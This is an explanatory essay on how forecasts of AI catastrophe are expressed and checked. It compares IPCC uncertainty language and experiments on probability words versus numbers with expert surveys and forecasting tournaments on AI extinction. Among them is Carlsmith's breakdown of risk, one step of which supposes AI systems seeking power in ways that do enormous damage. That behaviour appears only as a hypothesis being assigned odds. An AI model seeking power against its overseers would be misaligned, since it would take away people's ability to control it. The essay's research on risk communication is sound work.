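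The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 meters for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so there could be as much as a one in three chance that the rise falls outside the range. The report added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two meters could not be ruled out, because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes so poorly. Someone planning a beach café can probably work with the likely range, but the designer of a coastal nuclear plant also needs the two-meter figure.

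When one outcome depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise judging cause and effect separately. In 2021, for example, the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Even without knowing the odds of a collapse, it could judge that one would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather.

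The same separation would work for AI. Assessors could express high confidence that losing control of a system that runs a country's power grid would be disastrous, while reporting limited evidence and low agreement on whether anyone will lose control of such a system. This is the same idea as splitting $P(E)$ into $P(C)$ and $P(E \mid C)$, except that assessors can leave one of the two without a number.

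Leaving out the number makes the statement easier to misread, though. In 2007 the IPCC called a large abrupt change in the Atlantic circulation during this century "very unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 10%. The 2021 statement has no such limit. Many readers will probably take "medium confidence" that the circulation won't collapse to mean something like a 60% chance that it won't, and so a 40% chance that it will. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that nobody should read confidence as a probability, but American readers of the 2017 assessment on Russian interference were tempted to do the same. "Cannot rule out" is no better, since it fits a chance of 0.1% as well as one of 20%.

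The IPCC defines "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" to include those whose probability is *not well known*, as well as those whose probability is low. A reader who sees only the label will assume that the probability is low. AI catastrophe would fit the definition, but many of the people who worry about it would reasonably object to the label.

### What carries over to AI

IPCC authors can use likelihood terms because they know how carbon dioxide traps heat, have thermometer records going back to the nineteenth century, and can run a physical model many times and compare its results with what happened. The IPCC has published projections since 1990, so anyone can check the early ones against the warming that followed. No comparable model connects today's AI systems to human extinction, and there are no past cases to test one on.

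Under the 2010 rules, AI extinction would therefore probably belong in the top row of the table of reporting rules, where the processes are poorly known and authors report only evidence and agreement. The rules allow authors to base a likelihood on formal surveys of experts, but authors are also expected to have high or very high confidence in the result. An author team would struggle to claim that much confidence when one group's estimate is 0.1% and another's is 25%.

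Climate research also has poorly understood questions, such as ice-sheet collapse and the effects of government policies, and on these it differs less from AI. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* is a recent attempt to adapt the IPCC's rules to policy effects. The IPCC practices that suit AI best are those used for questions that models can't answer, such as rating evidence and agreement, judging causes and effects separately, and reporting the worst cases even without odds.

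Some AI questions are more like those in ordinary climate science. Researchers test new models on the same tasks year after year, so a report could reasonably use a likelihood term, with its range, for how well models will do on a coding test next year. For extinction, the same report might have to stop at "limited evidence, low agreement". A minister would learn that experts disagree, but not whether they are arguing over a probability of 0.1% or 25%.

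## What changes when a forecast is given as a number

A minister who reads "limited evidence, low agreement" could ask each expert for a percentage instead. The usual objection in intelligence work is that readers will mistake a numerical guess for a measurement. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that numerical ratings in its estimate on Iraq "would imply more rigor than we intend." People who dislike p(doom) figures often raise a similar objection.

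The objection is a claim about how people behave, so researchers can test it. They can also test how giving a number affects the forecaster, and the forecaster's reputation if the forecast later looks wrong.

### Testing the illusion of rigor

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), knew of no earlier direct test. They reasoned that if numbers do create an illusion of rigor, officials who see them might be more willing to approve a risky operation. These officials might also react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or see less need to wait for more intelligence.

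The main experiment involved 208 national security officials at an American military college and 1,458 people recruited online. They read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. A randomly chosen group saw every likelihood in words, and the rest saw percentages. Each person then rated their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

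In the middle version of the rescue, three American aid workers were "likely" (65%) to be in a particular compound in Syria. If they were there, it was "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive. There was an "even chance" (50%) that American soldiers would be wounded or killed, and the raid was "unlikely" (35%) to harm civilians nearby.

Numbers did not make people more willing to act. Among the online respondents, support for action was on average 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among the officials it was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance. The effect on officials was significant in only one of the nine scenario versions, the middling hostage rescue, where support was 0.92 points lower.

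This result was probably not a fluke, even though it was the only significant one out of nine. The researchers also gave the middling rescue to 199 officials at a second college. Average support was lower with numbers than with words (4.52 against 5.33), and willingness to wait was higher (4.11 against 3.14). The online respondents reacted to this version in the same way. Numbers did not amplify people's reactions, since they did not increase support for the most promising plans.

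One possible reason percentages make a rescue less attractive is that they are easier to combine than words. The chance of getting the hostages out alive was $0.65 \times 0.80$, or 52%, and in the scenario their captors would almost certainly kill them if the raid failed. "Likely" and "very likely" sound better than a roughly even chance. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, found that people multiply and average probabilities more accurately when they get single numbers instead of words.

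Another possible explanation is that the percentages described a worse mission than the words did. In earlier research cited by Friedman and colleagues, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. An official who read the words that way was considering a raid with a 59% chance of success and less than half the stated danger to civilians. A chart showed the words in order along a line, which may have narrowed the gap. If this explanation is right, the officials who saw words misjudged the risk, and those who saw numbers weren't especially cautious.

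Either way, the experiment is good evidence against the illusion of rigor in decisions like hostage rescues, but weaker evidence about AI. Both versions of the rescue stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, which a headline quoting somebody's p(doom) may leave out. The percentages were also round, and none in the middling rescue was below 35%. The experiment did not test whether a figure like 0.38%, which looks calculated, would mislead readers.

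It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI. For the officials, it meant not sending soldiers into Syria yet. People disagree about whether halting AI development or continuing it would be the drastic step, so the result doesn't indicate which side would gain if everyone used percentages.

### The price of a gamble

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found that words can make people more cautious than numbers. They gave 200 people in Britain a series of lottery tickets, each paying £2 if it won. Of these people, 149 saw the chance of winning as an IPCC term, such as "likely", and 51 saw it as a percentage. Everyone named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price, which gave people a reason to name their true minimum.

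| Chance of winning | Expected value | Average price, number | Average price, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | 198p | 173p | 163p |

Later, the people who saw words said what percentage they thought each one meant. This let the researchers compare the number group with people who had understood a word roughly as intended, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser could not do. Among these people, words still lowered the price by about 14 pence at 50% and 23 pence at 75%. The differences at the other three levels were not significant.

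So people valued a "likely" win less than a 75% chance of winning, even when they thought "likely" meant 75%. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Someone who reads "likely" as 75% can't be sure that the writer meant that.

This is consistent with the hostage experiment. A lottery ticket has a single probability, and describing it in words makes it vaguer. The rescue depended on several probabilities, and describing them in words made it hard to notice that the combined chance of success was not very good. An expert's single overall estimate of AI risk is more like the ticket. If she lists the chances that developers build a dangerous system, lose control of it and fail to recover, her estimate is more like the rescue, and numbers would let readers calculate the overall likelihood.

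The fall in price probably doesn't apply to AI catastrophe, which would be a loss and, on most estimates, an unlikely one. The experiment involved only small gains, and earlier research suggests that people may be averse to ambiguity only when a gain is moderately or highly likely.

The prices at 1% give less reason to hope that numbers will help readers think clearly about rare events. People told "1%" and people told "exceptionally unlikely" both wanted about 75p for a ticket worth 2p on average, so there was no sign that the number led to a more sensible price. However, little money was at stake, and each ticket came from an urn of ten, which may have made a 1% chance hard to picture.

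The format also matters when several forecasters agree. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports on studies in which people saw more than one forecast of the same event. Almost 90% of those who saw numbers averaged them. Those who saw words were more likely to make an extreme forecast of their own, as if two people saying "likely" made the event very likely.

A reader can reasonably be more certain than any single forecaster if the forecasters have separate evidence. Two witnesses who each saw half of an accident should convince you more than one would. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so a reader who hears five of them call a catastrophe "unlikely" shouldn't conclude that it is almost impossible.

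### Numbers and overconfidence

Asking for a number can also change the forecast. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online to judge 35 statements about world affairs. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, but five were forecasts. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from seven probability words.

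The people who used numbers had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% online, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The officials' percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the words. Someone who is fairly sure of a claim may write "95%", but on a list of seven terms she may pick "very likely", which stands for about 80%. If the claim is false, her squared error is 0.90 with the number and 0.64 with the term. If it is true, her squared error is less than 0.04 lower with the number.

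The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers had to turn the words into numbers to score them. When they used the meanings people typically give the words, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for the online group. The gap also came mostly from the weakest forecasters. Among people with better than median scores, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words.

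Forecasts given in words can be overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Among officials who answered in words, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The numerical answers had an average Brier score of 0.280 (lower is better), and 68% of the officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

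Officials who spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident did better, averaging 0.274 compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better). But even they would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

The answers also depended on which way round Friedman asked a question. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to about 100%, but they came to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A survey on AI could guard against this by asking half its experts for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the other half for the chance of reaching 2100 without one.

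AI forecasts are probably overconfident too. Friedman suspects that officials are overconfident partly because they rarely find out how accurate they are, and nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. He advises readers to treat a 10% chance as closer to 40%. That is reasonable for his survey, which contained a fairly even mix of true and false statements, and in which statements rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. But the correction doesn't suit forecasts of extinction, where it would make even a skeptic's estimate alarming.

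### What rounding throws away

Even if weak forecasters do better with words, the record of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, suggests that not everyone should use them. The 888,328 forecasts that Friedman and colleagues used to test the value of fine distinctions came from this tournament, in which 1,832 volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

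To imitate vaguer language, the researchers divided the probability scale into bands, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 2% chance of losing power, and the president stays. Her squared error is 0.0004. On the official American scale, her forecast falls in the 1–5% band, so it becomes 3%, and the error rises to 0.0009. With seven equal bands it becomes 7%, and the error is about 0.005. With only two bands it becomes 25%, and the error is 0.0625, about 156 times the original.

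| Bands | Language they imitate | Accuracy lost, all forecasters | Accuracy lost, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official | Current American probability words | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal | An older American set of words | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | "We assess" or "we judge" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their scores were close to zero, so a small added error is a large percentage increase. A few questions also raise the averages. On the median question, grouping the superforecasters' forecasts into two bands worsened their scores by 142%, while using the seven official bands worsened them by 1.7%.

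The first row gives some support for using words, since most forecasters lost almost nothing when their percentages were converted to official terms. But rounding assumes that every reader takes "very unlikely" to mean the middle of its band. Real readers often place it outside the band, so the loss in practice is probably larger.

The narrow bands at the ends of the official scale explain much of its advantage over a scale with seven equal bands. Rounding only the forecasts between 0 and 14% reduced the superforecasters' accuracy by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. For the tournament as a whole, the average loss was 3.4%, and rounding slightly improved accuracy on the median question. The distinction between a 2% and a 10% chance therefore seems to carry information when a very good forecaster makes it, but little when most other people do.

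That is encouraging, up to a point, for people who want numbers for rare events. The study compared bands with whole percentages, so it can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.4% one. The forecasts were also for events only 76 days away on average, and the year 2100 is about 350 times as far off. Friedman and colleagues caution that their results don't describe forecasts over several years. The findings could reasonably apply to whether a government will pass an AI law by next spring, but not to whether AI will cause human extinction this century. An extinction forecast also raises the separate problem of how anyone could check it.

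Numbers may have made forecasts worse in one study and better in the other because the forecasters worked under different conditions. The officials answered a single survey, without practice or feedback. The tournament forecasters could return to a question and revise their answers, and some worked in teams or had an hour of training. Both teamwork and training increased the number of useful distinctions they could draw. Education and numeracy made no clear difference, so the people Kent called poets could probably learn to use percentages. There is also some evidence from professionals. Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the forecasts were underconfident.

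A single percentage from an AI researcher who has never forecast anything before may therefore be more extreme than her knowledge justifies. If she switched to "likely" or "unlikely", readers would also have to guess what she meant. She would do better to practice on questions that resolve within a few months, though nobody knows how much of that skill would carry over to forecasts about 2100.

### The forecaster's reputation

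Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, agree with Kent that probability words can help a forecaster save face after an error, though readers may not accept the excuse.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this in online experiments with 258 and 601 people from the United States and Canada. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser told some of them that a large rise was "unlikely" and others that it had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment), so they did not buy. The rest heard that a rise was "likely" or had a 70% or 75% chance, and bought the stock. Participants then learned whether the stock had gone up or down, and rated how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser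 in future.

When the stock rose against the odds, the adviser who had given a low percentage kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely", but when it fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was judged more credible. In the larger experiment, the percentage's advantage when the stock rose was 0.8 standard deviations, and the word's advantage when it fell was 0.46. For high probabilities, the format made no difference to credibility, whether the forecast turned out right or wrong.

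The reason seems to be that "unlikely" sounds like advice. Like the IPCC's negative phrases, it draws attention to the event not happening, and participants took it as a clear recommendation not to invest. They thought "about a 25% chance" gave a clearer probability but a less clear recommendation. A forecaster who seems to give clear advice gets more of the credit or blame for how it turns out.

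The vagueness of "unlikely" did not help the adviser who used it when the stock then rose. In the second experiment, participants took the word to mean 48% on average, which is a much more accurate forecast than 25% if the stock rises, with a squared error of 0.27 against 0.56. They still found the adviser who said "unlikely" less credible than the one who said 25%. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had worked out, the accuracy of the probability made no measurable difference to credibility.

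This could give people who talk about AI risk an incentive to describe the chance of extinction in words rather than numbers. Suppose one expert says that AI is "unlikely" to cause human extinction by 2040, and another gives it a 20% chance. If humanity is still here in 2040, the first may get more credit, though both may have meant the same thing. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to blame the first expert. If the forecasts were instead about a disaster that people survive, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid, giving a number would spare the second expert some of the blame.

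Applying these findings to AI means extrapolating from a single scenario about a missed profit, in which the outcome arrived within a year and nobody's life was at risk. Collins and Mandel suspect that implied advice might have an even stronger effect on decisions about saving lives. The tendency to hear advice in a probability word seems more likely to carry over to AI than the exact pattern of credit and blame, because readers encounter the word decades before anyone learns the outcome.

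Collins and Mandel recommend that experts give the forecast as a number and argue for any advice separately. An AI researcher could write that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 5%, then explain in another paragraph why she thinks governments should license the largest models. A minister could then reject the licensing plan and still use the 5%, or judge the plan on its merits even if he thought the 5% was too high.

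## Where AI catastrophe probabilities come from and how far they can be checked

An expert who says "5%" may have thought of the number during an interview, typed it into a survey form, or settled on it after months of argument with other forecasters. These methods produce very different figures, and some leave more reasoning than others for other people to test.

### Individuals' estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate shocked many people, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that influential figures in AI had been giving similar odds for years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two much higher estimates, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential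 Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one near 0% and one near 100%.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Reported deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | none |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
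| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI | about 50% | human extinction | none |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | existential catastrophe | none |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to who is most worried. Amodei's figure is higher than Hinton's, but it is for things going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying. Williams' 70% is conditional on there being no regulation or slowdown. If he thinks there is an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate is 35%.

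A list like this also can't show what experts in general think, because journalists quote people who give striking numbers and leave out researchers who have never thought about extinction.

Individuals can make their estimates easier to check by showing how they reached them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar quotes, broke the risk by 2070 into steps. He gave a 65% chance that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position, and 80% that there are strong incentives to build them. He then gave 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% that some of these seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each step assumes the earlier ones, so he multiplied them:

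$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.14$$

Splitting the estimate into steps lets a critic say which step is wrong. Multiplying the steps' probabilities together also helps explain why people's totals are so far apart. Someone who puts 80% on each of the four steps gets 41%, and someone who puts 40% on each gets less than 3%.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted in the fall of 2023 took part, or 2,778 people, and many of them answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

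| What the researchers judged the probability of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first. If humanity dies out because it can't control AI, AI advances have caused its extinction, so the second event is part of the first and cannot be more probable. No researcher saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a gap this large between two random groups is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey found the same pattern. Perhaps people find extinction easier to imagine when a question names a way for it to happen.

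Adding a deadline made little difference. Either most of the worried researchers expect the danger within a century, or they didn't give the deadline much thought.

The median and the mean are far apart because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, the same as in the first row. If the fifth researcher answered 100% instead, the median would stay at 5% and the mean would rise to 24.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of the real respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that the typical researcher says 5%, that the average answer is 16%, or that more than two in five researchers say at least 10%.

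A minister who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the expected loss depends on the average probability. If he suspects that many of the highest answers are careless, the median is safer.

Other answers in the survey give some reason for that suspicion. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of almost 70 years is hard to defend. The date for tasks also depended on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. It was 17 years away when they gave a probability and asked for the year, and 34 years away when they gave a year and asked for the probability.

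Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. That could mean the arguments are convincing, or that worried people spend more time reading about the risk.

### Newer surveys

The 2023 survey is getting old, but Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used it as the human benchmark. Other recent surveys have mostly used different questions, so they can't replace it.

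In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks the risk is 2% can be concerned about it and still consider claims of 20% overstated.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. Karanam presents this as a corrective to the headlines about extinction. The result shows that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but the question measured worry, not probability. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still answer "misinformation",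 because she sees that happening already.

Who is asked matters even more than the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put an adapted version of the 2023 question to people attending a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they were asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Only one of the seven answer ranges was below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was 0.1% had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%.

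Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 additional opinions. Anyone who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) may nonetheless think there is a consensus at around 10%.

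### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies ways to improve forecasts, persuaded 169 people to spend months on the question of extinction, which a survey respondent may answer in a minute. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. According to Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with FRI, the participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. FRI gave prizes for good written explanations.

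FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. This rewards people for understanding other people's views, which is useful only if those views are accurate. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, but mainly because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

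| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for 2030 was 200 times as high. Part of the gap may come from the experts' ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

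Whether the superforecasters saw AI or nuclear weapons as the greater threat also depends on the outcome, so a headline could fairly name either. They thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although everyone had an incentive to share their best arguments.

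Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts was about what would happen once advanced AI existed, rather than how soon it would arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked some of the participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor, or would transform the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a much smaller ratio, which suggests that the superforecasters partly expected any disaster to take longer.

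These conditional figures are a little unreliable because the follow-up question was about "human extinction" and didn't specify AI as the cause. Some people may have included extinction from nuclear war or pandemics.

The two groups agreed more about what to do than about the size of the risk, on which their estimates differed eightfold. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

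### One in 50, or one in 30 million

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which is between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

In a follow-up, FRI asked the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of known odds, including a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median answer for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier estimate of 2%, or 1 in 50.

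Percentages may push people's estimates up, because people mostly use them for events that are neither very rare nor almost certain, and "1%" already feels tiny. But examples about lightning and future presidents may push estimates down by making odds of one in several million seem like normal answers. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A survey that gave the same examples as percentages would help separate the two effects.

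Neither number is a good guide to what the public believes. Someone with a settled view that the risk was about 2% would have written "1 in 50" whatever the examples were. Most of the graduates probably had no settled view and made up a number that fit the examples on the form.

It would be more serious if experts' numbers depended just as much on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, though their expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. Even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds cut the researchers' median by a factor of only ten, it would fall from the familiar 5% to 1 in 200.

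### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

Most of the evidence on these forecasters' accuracy comes from questions with early deadlines. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of those 38 were about what AI could do.

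| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

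The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, and the methods would probably have missed any that did.

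FRI had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

In July 2026 FRI claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, according to *The copier line* (2026). Even if FRI is right, skill on questions that resolve soon does not prove that a forecaster, human or AI, is right about extinction.

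### The 2025 and 2026 panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced FRI's panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make new forecasts every month. FRI also puts questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round of forecasts in which panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress.

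Splitting the forecast like this is useful because readers can see which scenario unfolds and use the figure for it. Anyone who wants a single overall figure also needs the chance of rapid progress, and an earlier attempt to estimate that chance shows how easily a survey result can change meaning when it is reported. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which FRI's report, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), first presented as the probability of that scenario. FRI changed the wording after critics objected. The difference is considerable, since someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may also be sure that most of the panel will choose something slower.

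The panel's experts gave lower figures than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who put the same sort of catastrophe at 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. But these were different groups, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

The tournament's AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%. To find out which kind of forecaster is better calibrated, a researcher would ideally collect many questions on which they gave these two answers, and count how often the events happened. If the true rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ questions is

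$$P(\text{no events}) = (1-p)^n$$

With 100 questions, the chance of seeing no events is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, if the true rate is 3%, and $0.996^{100}$, or about 67%, if it is 0.4%. Seeing no events would therefore favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1. That is good evidence but not proof, and chance could easily reverse it. One event would reduce the ratio to less than 2 to 1, and two would favor the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

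Showing that even 0.4% is too high would take far longer. At that rate, a run of about 750 questions without an event would be as surprising as a run of 100 at a rate of 3%.

Extinction forecasts can be checked against only one outcome, and humanity's survival to 2100 would favor a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3% by a factor of only about 1.03. Researchers can use questions about smaller disasters instead, but the answers are rarely independent. The answers to a hundred questions about AI disasters in a hundred countries would mostly depend on the same few facts, such as how capable the models become and how well developers control them, so they might easily all turn out the same way.

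### What people can check now

A forecast is resolvable if its event and date are defined well enough for someone to judge it right or wrong later. The panel has made several resolvable forecasts about AI dangers that are large but survivable. One is about whether AI will cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters see a one in four chance that the event will happen by 2031, if it happens at all. So there may be some evidence of the panel's accuracy within a few years, although a disaster that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction.

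Defining a forecasting question precisely makes it harder for both sides to claim they were right, but it can also exclude events that seem to be what the question was about. The experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

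People can check whether forecasts are consistent without waiting to see what happens. Nobody should give extinction a higher probability than a catastrophe that includes it, or give an event a higher probability of happening by 2050 than by 2100. The tournament's medians pass both tests, while answers to the 2023 survey's question about losing control of AI failed a similar one. Passing such tests shows that a forecaster has been careful, but not that the forecast is right, since forecasts of 0.38% and 3% can both pass.

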